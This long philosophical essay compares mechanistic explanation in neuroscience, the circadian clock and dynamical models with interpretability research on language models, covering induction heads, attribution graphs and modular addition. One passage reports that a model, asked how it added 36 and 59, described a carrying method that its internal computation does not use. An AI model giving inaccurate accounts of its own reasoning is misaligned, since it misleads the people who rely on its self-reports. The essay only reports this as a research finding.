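Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, relied on a technique that breaks the loop. A *voltage clamp* is a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current is needed. With the voltage fixed, the currents could no longer influence one another through it, and Hodgkin and Huxley could measure how each one changed with time. They summarised the results in an equation for the total current I through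 a patch of membrane:

I = C × dV/dt + G_K × n⁴ × (V − E_K) + G_Na × m³ × h × (V − E_Na) + G_L × (V − E_L)

- The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does. C is its capacity, and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage V is changing.
- The second term is the potassium current. G_K is the greatest possible conductance for potassium, and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at that moment. E_K is the voltage at which no net potassium flows, so the current grows as V moves away from it.
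- The third term is the sodium current, in which m³h plays the same role as n⁴. The variable m rises quickly after a depolarisation, and h falls slowly, which shuts the current off.
- The last term is a small leak of chloride and other ions, with a constant conductance.

The variables n, m and h each follow an equation of the same form. For n it is

dn/dt = α × (1 − n) − β × n

The fraction n of certain membrane particles in the "open" position depends on the rate α at which closed particles open and the rate β at which open ones close. Both rates depend on the voltage. At a fixed voltage, n settles at α/(α + β). In one axon n was about 0.32 at rest, so n⁴ was about 0.01 and the membrane had 1% of its maximum potassium conductance. When Hodgkin and Huxley depolarised the axon by 109 mV, n rose to about 0.96 and the conductance rose to 85% of its maximum.

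Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because potassium conductance rises with a delay but falls without one, and a variable raised to a power behaves this way. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

They then put the loop back together. If a whole stretch of axon fires at once, no current flows along it, so I is zero and the equation gives the rate at which the voltage changes. By calculating this in small steps, they reproduced the shape of the impulse, its threshold, and the period afterwards in which the axon is hard to excite. For a travelling impulse, they had to guess the speed. The calculated voltage returned to rest only if the guess was right, and otherwise headed towards infinity. They found a speed of 18.8 metres a second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. They had taken all the constants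 from clamped axons and adjusted none of them to fit the impulse.

A system can have parts that researchers can study separately even when those parts interact much too strongly for the system to be nearly decomposable. The sodium and potassium currents interact strongly whenever the axon fires, but a drug can block either one without changing how the other responds to a given voltage. Woodward requires a mechanism's components to be independent in this sense, which is compatible with strong interactions between them.

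### Do the equations explain the impulse?

Craver denies that the equations alone explain the impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear without showing why they move. He adds that an equation does not show which of its variables are causes. For example, one can use the same formula to calculate a pendulum's swing time from its length or its length from its swing time, but only the length is a cause of the other. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, he uses the case to argue against the covering-law model, which holds that deriving a phenomenon from laws explains it. The features of the impulse can be derived from equations that include laws of physics, so on that view Hodgkin and Huxley had an explanation, which Craver denies.

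Bogen largely agrees. His paper *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model* attributes much of the equations' importance to their use in applying results from the squid to other neurons.

Craver relies on Hodgkin and Huxley's warning that their equations were only an empirical description. But in the next paragraph they wrote that simple changes in permeability in response to voltage are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had reproduced. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, takes both passages seriously. He distinguishes the question of how a channel opens from the question of how the opening of many channels produces an impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley could not answer the first, but Levy argues that they answered the second with a deliberately abstract picture in which the membrane has many gates, each either open or shut and each responding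 to the voltage independently of the rest.

They had some evidence for this picture. When they depolarised the axon, they found no brief outward current before the inward one. There would have been one if carrier molecules had carried the sodium across, as they first supposed. Warming the axon also made the sodium conductance rise much faster but had little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates without adding more of them.

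Better evidence came in 1980, when Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher recorded the currents through single sodium channels. Each current switched on and off abruptly and at random, but the sum of several hundred recordings looked like the smooth current of a whole cell, because random variations tend to average out. If each channel is open half the time, the number open at once typically varies by about 10% among 100 channels, but by only 1% among 10,000. Levy points out that this confirmed the picture without revealing anything about the structure of a channel.

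Levy describes the membrane's behaviour as the sum of what its channels do. This is true of its conductance at a given voltage, but not of the impulse, which depends on feedback. Each channel that opens changes the voltage and so makes other channels more likely to open.

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that the equations make causal claims, and his best evidence is that one of these claims was wrong. The equations treat the process that shuts off the sodium current as separate, with its own response to voltage. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas removed this process with enzymes inside the axon, and the sodium channels still opened. This showed that the process was separate, as the equations implied, but the results suggested that it does not respond to voltage independently. If the equations can be wrong about the result of an intervention,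 they are more than a summary of data.

Pence also thinks that a demand for molecular detail would be too strict. Biologists still say that a channel undergoes a "conformational change" but can't describe every step, so by that standard nobody has explained the impulse yet.

Levy and Pence seem right about the impulse, and Craver seems right about the channels. The poison tetrodotoxin prevents impulses by blocking sodium channels. Setting G_Na to zero in the equations also abolishes the impulse, because without a sodium current nothing drives the voltage up. But the equations don't describe what the poison does to the membrane. In 1952 the explanation of the impulse stopped at ions flowing through the membrane and the membrane's permeability changing. Both are activities, even though nobody could yet explain the change in permeability.

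### A clock that depends on its rates

Fruit flies are active at certain times of day, and they keep a rhythm of about 24 hours even in constant darkness. Part of the mechanism is a gene called *period* and its protein, PER. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA and uses the RNA to make PER. Enzymes attach phosphate groups to the protein, and some of it enters the nucleus, where it suppresses the copying of its own gene. Meanwhile, the cell breaks PER down. As the protein disappears, the suppression ends and the cell makes more. RNA levels peak several hours before protein levels.

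Every arrow in this description has a verb, but the description doesn't establish that the level of PER must rise and fall. The same entities and activities could produce a constant level, at which the cell makes PER exactly as fast as it breaks it down. A float valve in a water tank also uses negative feedback, and it normally keeps the water level steady.

Whether a feedback loop oscillates can depend on how many stages it has and how strong the feedback is. In a simple model, each substance in a chain drives production of the next, the last suppresses production of the first, and all break down at the same rate. Near the balance point, a 1% rise in the last substance cuts production of the first by g%. With only two substances, any disturbance dies away however large g is. With three, it grows into a lasting oscillation only if g is more than 8. This threshold falls to 4 with four substances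 and about 2.9 with five, because each extra stage delays the feedback, and a longer delay lets the levels overshoot further before the suppression takes effect.

Goldbeter (1995), in *A Model for Circadian Oscillations in the Drosophila Period Protein (PER)*, built a more realistic version. It has five equations, which the Physiome Project, an online library of biological models, reproduces. They track the messenger RNA, PER with no phosphate groups, PER with one, PER with two, and PER in the nucleus. The first is

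dM/dt = v × Kⁿ / (Kⁿ + Pⁿ) − w × M / (L + M)

Here M is the amount of RNA and P is the amount of PER in the nucleus. The first term is the rate at which the cell makes RNA. It is close to v when there is little PER, falls to half of v when P equals K, and falls more steeply if the exponent n is larger. (This n is unrelated to Hodgkin and Huxley's n.) The second term is the rate at which the cell breaks RNA down, which cannot exceed w. L is the amount of RNA at which this rate is half of w.

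Goldbeter found that the system oscillates only if the maximum rate at which the cell can break down PER lies between two critical values. Outside that range, the same proteins act on one another in the same ways, but there is no rhythm. The rate at which PER enters the nucleus must also lie between two limits. He also concluded that attaching several phosphate groups to PER helps to sustain the rhythm because it takes time. Some flies with mutations in *period* have days of about 19 hours and others of about 29, and he suggested that their cells break PER down at different rates.

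The model left out some parts. Leloup and Goldbeter (1998) added a second protein, TIM, which binds to PER. Light causes the cell to break down TIM, which is how daylight resets the clock.

Biologists therefore cannot predict the rhythm from a list of parts, or even from a list of parts and their activities. This is a problem for the idea that productive continuity makes a phenomenon intelligible, because biologists can trace the PER loop without gaps and still not know whether it oscillates. It is less of a problem for activities themselves, which have rates and durations that Goldbeter's equations describe. But biologists have to calculate what several activities with particular rates will do together.

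Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the combination *dynamic mechanistic explanation*. In *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, they argue that researchers have to take a mechanism apart and also work out how the parts fit together, how their operations are coordinated in real time, and how the mechanism interacts with its surroundings. A model of the circadian clock tests a proposal about how the parts fit together and how their operations are coordinated. If the proposed parts cannot keep oscillating at any realistic rates, biologists have probably missed something.

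In mammals, some of the organisation lies outside the cell. Bechtel's *Mechanists Must be Holists Too* describes research on the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain region that acts as the body's main clock. A stable rhythm there depends on how the cells synchronise, and the clock inside each cell is also connected to the cell's metabolism. Biologists first described a clock within a single cell, then found that its regularity depends partly on the network. They could keep the parts they had identified but had to extend the mechanism's boundary beyond the single cell.

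### Explanations that cite no activities

Goldbeter's equations describe named molecules. Other scientists explain behaviour with equations that contain no terms for parts, and Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argue that these explanations are complete without a mechanism.

A standard example is the model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. Hold out both index fingers and wag them from side to side in parallel, so that both point left and then both point right. If you speed up, at some point your fingers will switch to moving in mirror image, towards each other and then apart. If you start in mirror image and speed up, they won't switch. The model describes this with one variable, φ, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

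dφ/dt = −a × sin φ − 2b × sin 2φ

Mirror-image movement corresponds to φ = 0, which is always stable, so small disturbances die away. Parallel movement corresponds to φ = 180°, which is stable only if b is more than a quarter of a. The model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers speed up, so above a certain speed only mirror-image movement is stable. It also predicts that just before the fingers switch from parallel to mirror-image movement, they will wobble more and take longer to recover from a nudge, as experimenters later found.

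Zednik (2011) reports that philosophers have often treated such explanations as covering-law explanations, because the explanations derive the behaviour from a general equation. He thinks this is wrong for several well-known cases, in which researchers use dynamical equations to describe how the parts of a mechanism change together. The finger model is harder to interpret this way, because a and b do not stand for any known nerve or muscle.

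Philippe Huneman's examples rely on the structure of a network. Suppose an ecosystem has 100 species, and 99 of them are linked only to the remaining one. If a random species dies out, there is a 99% chance that the rest will still be connected. If the species instead form a single chain, there is a 98% chance that the loss will split it in two. The shape of the network explains the difference, whether the links stand for eating, pollinating or anything else.

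The links still have to represent something that affects the outcome. If two species were linked whenever their names began with the same letter, the shape of the network would not explain which species survive. So a network explanation requires activities of some kind, but it need not specify which ones. This fits the definition of a mechanism, which includes organisation as well as entities and activities. It fits less well with the idea that activities always provide the explanation, because here replacing one activity with another makes no difference.

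### Must a model's variables stand for parts of a mechanism?

David Kaplan and Craver replied to the dynamicists in 2011 with a requirement they called "model-to-mechanism mapping". They argued that in a successful explanatory model in neuroscience, the variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components. On their view, a model that does not meet this requirement may predict a phenomenon very well, but it only describes the phenomenon.

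| Model | What maps onto a mechanism | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin and Huxley | Voltage, currents and conductances | The exact powers of n, m and h, as far as anyone knew in 1952 |
| Goldbeter | Amounts of RNA and of PER in different forms and places | The number of phosphate groups, which the model simplifies |
| Haken, Kelso and Bunz | Nothing inside the body that anyone had identified | a and b; φ describes the behaviour itself |
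| The food web | Species and the links between them | Nothing, but the model omits what happens along each link |

Craver argues that even a model that predicts well should meet this requirement, because knowing a mechanism gives people more control. He supports this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. Povinelli put a peanut in a clear tube with a trap in its floor, and three of seven chimpanzees learned to push it out from the side that avoided the trap. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they still avoided it. They had apparently learned a rule without understanding why it worked. Similarly, the finger model can predict what will happen if someone speeds up, but not if an injury cuts a particular nerve.

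This shows that knowing a mechanism is useful, which a dynamicist can accept, but not that a model without one explains nothing. Craver measures explanation by the range of "what if" questions a model lets us answer. The finger model explains something by this measure, because we can use it to answer questions about speed and nudges.

Kaplan and Craver have since clarified the requirement in response to critics who thought it meant that a more detailed model is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they claim in their 2020 paper only that some details are necessary. Gabriel Siegel and Craver added in 2024 that a law that merely describes a phenomenon can still help explain an event by giving its cause, as when a rise in temperature explains why a balloon expanded.

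On this view, the finger model can explain that somebody's fingers switched at a certain moment because they had reached a certain speed, but it does not explain how the nervous system coordinates two fingers. This division is sensible and leaves the two sides less to disagree about. Chemero and Silberstein could still object that the general pattern, in which one kind of movement loses its stability, most needs explaining, and that the equation explains it.

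*Minimal models* are a harder case. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some models explain a phenomenon by showing that almost any arrangement of parts would produce it, as long as the parts satisfy a few general constraints. For example, very different fluids flow in the same large-scale patterns, and a model can reproduce these patterns with unrealistically simple particles that correspond to nothing in water or oil. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a model meets the mapping requirement, and whether it matters if it doesn't. A mechanist can say that the model identifies the few relevant features of real fluids. But it is also worth explaining why the other details don't matter, and describing one fluid's molecules doesn't explain that.

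Scientists, too, still dispute what the nerve impulse is. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* compares the electrical account with a rival based on thermodynamics, in which the impulse is a pressure wave that briefly packs the membrane's fats more tightly. Supporters of the rival point out that an axon swells slightly as an impulse passes and gives off heat that it then largely reabsorbs, neither of which the 1952 equations describe. Drukarch and Wilhelmus (2025), in *Understanding the Scope of the Contemporary Controversy about the Physical Nature*, treat the question as open. The recordings from single channels and the effect of tetrodotoxin are strong evidence that ion currents drive the impulse, so the swelling and the heat may only accompany it. To find out, experimenters would have to change the mechanical wave without changing the currents and see whether the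 impulse changes too.

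## What counts as an activity inside a neural network?

Researchers disagree about what the parts of an artificial neural network are and what those parts do, even though they can read and change every number inside it and repeat an experiment exactly. Neuroscientists also still argue about what travels along an axon, partly because they cannot measure everything in it at once.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Six terms describe its workings:

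- *Weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same while the finished network runs.
- *Activations* are the numbers that the network calculates from a particular text.
- *Layers* are the successive stages of the calculation. Each layer reads the tokens' lists and adds to them.
- *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's list to another's. The artificial neurons in a layer work on each token separately.
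- *Features* are directions or patterns in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a number ending in 6.
- *Circuits* are connected sets of components that together perform some task.

Despite its name, an activation is a state, not an activity. It is a value at one point in a calculation, like the −70 mV voltage across a resting membrane. Researchers can record every state in a network, which is what a substantivalist would want for a cell. They also have the weights, so they know exactly how each state leads to the next. Machamer and colleagues objected that a list of states leaves out production, but the record and the weights together leave out nothing about production. Researchers lack only a description simple enough for them to understand why the network gave one answer and not another. So networks support the epistemic argument for activities better than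 the ontic one.

### Philosophers disagree about the parts

In 2000 Machamer and colleagues discussed only molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether their account also fits cognitive mechanisms. Philosophers have since applied it to *mechanistic interpretability*, the research field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, begin with organised entities and activities, then restate the idea in terms of parts that have properties and capacities and interact causally. A dualist about entities and activities would not accept that the two versions are equivalent. Millière and Buckner leave that dispute aside and aim to rule out what they call the "Re-description Fallacy", which is treating "it only multiplies matrices" or "it only predicts the next token" as an explanation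 of how a network does something.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also define a mechanism by its entities and activities. They agree with Kästner and Crook, who argued in 2024 that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. They point out that the obvious parts, such as single neurons and attention heads, often have no single identifiable role, so researchers turn to features instead. But "feature" can mean either a pattern of activations, which philosophers call the *vehicle* of a representation, or what the pattern represents, which is its *content*. Only the vehicle can be an entity in the network's mechanism, because a pattern that represents the Golden Gate Bridge can affect other patterns and the bridge cannot.

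Researchers disagree more sharply over whether a network has one correct set of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could discover them. They argue that each network contains a unique "ur-explanation" of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the activations at every layer as well as the final output. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition and think different ones may suit different purposes, such as controlling a network or detecting deception.

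In *feature splitting*, the number of features that researchers find, and how specific those features are, depends on how they set up the search. For *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model produces the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard rules out explanations that get the intermediate steps wrong, but it is less clear that researchers can use it to choose between one general "during" feature and several specific ones that add up to the same activations.

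In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe that different studies analyse different entities. They define a circuit as features linked by weights. On this definition, every arrow in a circuit stands for a number that shows how strongly one feature affects another, but not in what way. The same verb would fit every arrow, since every connection multiplies a value and adds the result to others. Dualists want more specific verbs, and the best-known circuit in language models shows how researchers can supply them.

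### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C D E A. A language model will often predict B next, because B followed A earlier. Researchers attribute this to *induction heads*, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022.

An attention head calculates a list of numbers called a *query* for the current token, and another called a *key* for each token up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. For example, if B's score is 5 and the other five tokens each score 0, B's share is about 97%. The head then takes information from the tokens in proportion to their shares and adds it to the current token's list. Saying that a head "attends" to B means only that B has a large share.

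Predicting B requires two heads in different layers. The table's middle column follows Millière and Buckner. They do not sort the steps into entities and activities, so the last column is an interpretation of their account.

| Step | What the heads do | As entities and activities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At B, a head in an early layer attends to the token just before and records in B's list that its predecessor was A | The first head *copies* A's identity to B's position |
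| 2 | At the second A, a head in a later layer looks for a token whose recorded predecessor is A | The query at the second A *matches* the key at B |
| 3 | The same head retrieves B's identity and records at the second A that B should come next | The second head *copies* B's identity to the last position |
| 4 | The final stage of the network converts this record into a score for each possible next token | The record *raises* the probability of B |

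If researchers said only that the model predicts B because it has an induction head, they would be naming an entity after the behaviour they wanted to explain, and "induction" would be a filler term in Craver's sense. The four steps explain more because they rule things out. A network with only one layer could not work this way, since the second head has to read what the first has written. The prediction should fail if a researcher erases the record of A from B's list. The prediction should also succeed for tokens that never appeared together in training, because the heads apply the same procedure whatever A and B are. Millière and Buckner compare the record of the previous token to a variable in a computer program, which can hold any value.

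Names are also misleading because heads with the same name can do different things. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied the attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found induction heads in early layers that match identical tokens, and "fuzzier" ones in middle layers that match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Both kinds copy in the same way. One fuzzy head that matches rhymes attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream", because the features it matched were for the vowel sound, and then copied the line break.

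One head can also do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues examined an early head that prior work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attention between year tokens is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986, which the researchers discovered only by trying every year. The name "line width head" would describe only one of the things this head does.

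### Adding 36 and 59

Individual neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, therefore trained a substitute for a model's neurons. The substitute consists of millions of features, only a few of which are active at once, and it approximately reproduces what the neurons add to each token's list. For a given prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs, along with "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The number on the arrow from one feature to another is

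activation of the first feature × strength of the connection

and the numbers on all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A short prompt can have millions of arrows. The researchers remove the least influential nodes and group similar features by hand, so the simplified diagrams they publish depend partly on their judgement.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. One deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths deal with approximate size, and one combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". Together, the paths produce the answer 95.

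Ameisen and colleagues call the middle features on each path "lookup table" features, and show why the network needs them. A feature adds up contributions from each number in the problem and is active only if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature was active whenever two digits add up to 5, as in 1+4 and 2+3. The combined total for these two problems equals the combined total for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. The feature would therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, although neither makes 5. So the network cannot detect the sum in one step, and needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits. Dualists can cite this as an example of interdependency, since what each entity can do determines which other entities the mechanism needs, though Ameisen and colleagues do not put it in these terms.

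To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features in the original model, one group at a time, to the negative of its normal value and recorded the effect on later features and on the answer. Reversing the "ends in 6" features changed the path for the last digit but mostly left the path for size alone, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The tests support the division into paths better than they support any account of how the paths produce a particular digit.

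The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in texts that are not about arithmetic, such as when the model has to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in the same activity in both settings, and that its label applies beyond one prompt.

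Identifying that activity is harder. "Adding" is true of the whole process but does not explain how it works. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph contains no such steps. "Looking up" and "estimating" fit it better, but both are interpretations of what the features do. The arrows show only that one feature raises or lowers another. Most of the explanation therefore comes from the labels on the nodes, whereas Machamer and colleagues locate a mechanism's continuity in its arrows.

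The arrows also don't show why an attention head moved information from one token to another, only what it moved. Ameisen and colleagues hold each head's attention fixed at its values on the original prompt, which makes the effects of features on one another simple to calculate. Their tests have the same restriction. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the matching that selected that token, so it contains step 3 of the induction circuit but not steps 1 and 2. Problems like this are one reason Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

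### Why a head attends where it does

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of what was missing. An attention head scores a token by multiplying a query by a key, and both can be broken down into features. The score is therefore a sum with one term for each pairing of a query feature with a key feature. If three features are active at the current token and two at an earlier one, there are six terms, plus some for constants and for whatever the features don't capture. The largest terms show which pairs are responsible for the head's attention.

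In the "Aunt Sally" case, researchers found that heads at the first "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because features for a first name pair up with features for a title before a name. These heads then mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The textbook circuit is therefore roughly right, but the heads match on several properties at once, not just the identity of the previous token.

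The same method revealed an activity that the researchers had not expected. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it first works out the sum and then compares it with 23. Some heads attend more strongly when two things fit together, and others when they don't. Here they respond to 18 and 23 being five apart. The model uses the same heads to confirm that bananas are yellow. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads, the answer changed to "No". In this model, checking a sum therefore seems to be a different activity from calculating it.

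A token's share of attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so explaining one score does not fully explain why the head attended to that token rather than another. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order, which must matter when a text mentions more than one aunt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) likewise divides attention scores among features, and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained.

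### Taking the weights apart

All these methods begin with activations, but other researchers divide up the weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the first of these *parameter decomposition* methods in 2025. It largely separated the weights for different tasks in very small networks, but it needed a lot of adjustment, and some of the mechanisms it found were still mixed together.

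*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical by splitting each table of weights into the simplest possible pieces. Each piece consists of two lists of numbers, v and u. When an input x arrives, the piece contributes

(v · x) × u

where v · x measures how much of the pattern v the input contains. In effect, the piece detects v and writes u. If the input contains none of v, the piece contributes nothing. The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

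*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version of the method to a small language model and draws attribution graphs whose nodes are pieces of the weights. This version also decomposes attention layers, which the substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained did not. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company, one pair of pieces attends to the previous token, which is step 1 of the induction circuit, and this pair is spread across several heads. Luger and colleagues had suspected that heads share some activities like this, but had no confirmed example in a large model. So "previous-token head" may misidentify the entity even when "attending to the previous token" correctly describes the activity. The researchers expect the methods to need further improvement for larger models.

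*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* calls each piece of the weights a "mechanism" and compares it to a little neural network. This is a mistake by the new mechanists' definitions, under which the mechanism exists only while an input passes through the weights. The weights exist even when nobody is running the network, so they give it only a capacity to copy or match, which Kaiser would not count as a component. A substantivalist might welcome the researchers' usage because it suggests that what a network does is already there in its properties. But the researchers can discover which pieces matter only by running the network on many texts, and they label a piece by what it does when it runs.

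### Does a chip copy anything?

A network runs on computer chips, where transistors switch and charges move. A sceptic could say that these are the only activities, and that "copying" and "matching" are ways of talking about arithmetic. Machamer and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a biologist writes a program to represent how a cell turns a sequence of DNA into a protein. When a computer runs the program, they say, it becomes "an actual mechanism of a very different kind". The chip performs some activity, even though it does not bond amino acids as a cell does.

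This account does not cover language models, but applied to them, it means that a network is only a description unless it is running. A running network is a real mechanism whose activities are whatever the hardware does. The sceptic and the dualist can agree on this, but they disagree about whether the hardware copies tokens as well as switching transistors.

A sceptic who accepts arithmetic as an activity but rejects "copying" as mere interpretation is being inconsistent. No transistor multiplies. People treat certain voltages as ones and others as zeros, and treat patterns of these as numbers, so "multiplying" is as much an interpretation of the chip as "copying" is. A consistent sceptic would have to say that the chip only moves charges. Biologists reject the same argument about cells. RNA polymerase transcribes a gene by binding, moving and joining, and they still count transcription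 as something it does. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that there is no special reason to treat any one level of description as the mechanistic one.

"Copying" also explains why the model predicted B, which "multiplying" cannot do because every head multiplies, including those that have nothing to do with induction. "Copying" passes the earlier test for filler terms as well, because it rules out some results. If a head copies the token after the match, changing that token should change the prediction in the same way.

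Copying also differs from bonding in that a simulation of copying leaves the same information in a second place, while a simulation of bonding joins no molecules. A process counts as copying because of how its result relates to the original, whatever the copier is made of. The same network can therefore copy a token on two different kinds of chip, just as different enzymes carry out phosphorylation in bacteria and in people.

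The verb "copy" is still a little too simple. The induction heads that Luger and colleagues examined take the information that a token *is* a line break and turn it into an instruction to *produce* one. This is more like transcribing DNA into RNA than like photocopying, since the result corresponds to the original without being identical to it. A substantivalist can still redescribe the copying as a change of state, as with dissolving salt.

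Copying meets only some of the criteria that Machamer and colleagues proposed for identifying activities. Its steps have a definite order, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, but it has no definite physical location. "Position 2" is a place in a text, and an engineer may divide the calculation for it among many chips or store its numbers in a different part of memory each time the network runs. Someone who watched the hardware without knowing the program would see charges moving but would have great difficulty finding where one token was copied to another.

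## Can experiments show which activity a network performs?

To show that a network copies or adds, researchers have to rule out other activities that would give the same answers. The best-studied case is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 is 1. Small networks learn it perfectly, but researchers disagree about how.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a dial with 59 positions. The networks they studied most closely represent each number as a point on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists many other studies that found such circles. Zhong and colleagues described two ways of computing with these points. The *Clock* method adds the angles of the two points being combined. The *Pizza* method finds the point halfway between the two, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

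### Adding angles and averaging points

On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30°. For 3 + 4, the Clock method adds 90° and 120° to get 210°, which is 7 o'clock. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between 3 and 4, at 105°, and doubles that angle to get 210° as well. Doubling also works for 9 + 10, on the other side of the dial. The midpoint is at 285°, and twice that is a full turn plus 210°, which is 7 o'clock again.

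For 1 + 7, the angles add up to 240°, which is 8 o'clock. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which has no angle. 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint but different answers, 10 and 12, so the midpoint doesn't determine the answer.

A network gives each possible answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a + b are

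Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas share a factor that is highest at the correct answer. The Pizza formula multiplies this factor by the midpoint's distance from the centre of a circle of radius 1. That distance is 0.97 for 3 + 4 and 0 for 1 + 7, so every answer to 1 + 7 scores zero.

Networks make up for this by using several circles with different *frequencies*, meaning that consecutive numbers are further apart on some circles than on others. In one Pizza network, consecutive numbers are 17/59 of a turn apart on one circle and 3/59 of a turn apart on another. For two numbers that differ by 10, the formula gives a factor of 0.03 on the 3/59 circle, where they are almost opposite, and 0.93 on the 17/59 circle, where they are fairly close together. When Zhong and colleagues left this network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right,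 compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

Some of the extra circles work best for the pairs that fail elsewhere. On a 12-hour dial, such a circle would move each number twice as far round, so 1 and 7 would both land on 2 o'clock. The point opposite is 8, the correct answer. Likewise, 2 and 8 would both land on 4 o'clock, opposite 10.

Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the two methods apart. They compared a network whose attention was fixed, so that it treated both numbers alike, with one whose attention worked normally.

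| Measurement | What it shows | Fixed attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether nudging either number's point has the same effect on an answer's score | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | How little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the numbers | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | Whether the network still makes errors without its other circles | 91.4% | 100% |

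Averaging treats the two points alike, so nudging either has the same effect, but adding angles requires multiplying the points' coordinates, so the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. On all three measurements, the network with fixed attention looks like Pizza and the other looks like Clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

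The two networks give the same answers and start from similar circles, so a dualist can say that they differ mainly in what they do with the circles. A substantivalist will point out that the networks' weights differ too.

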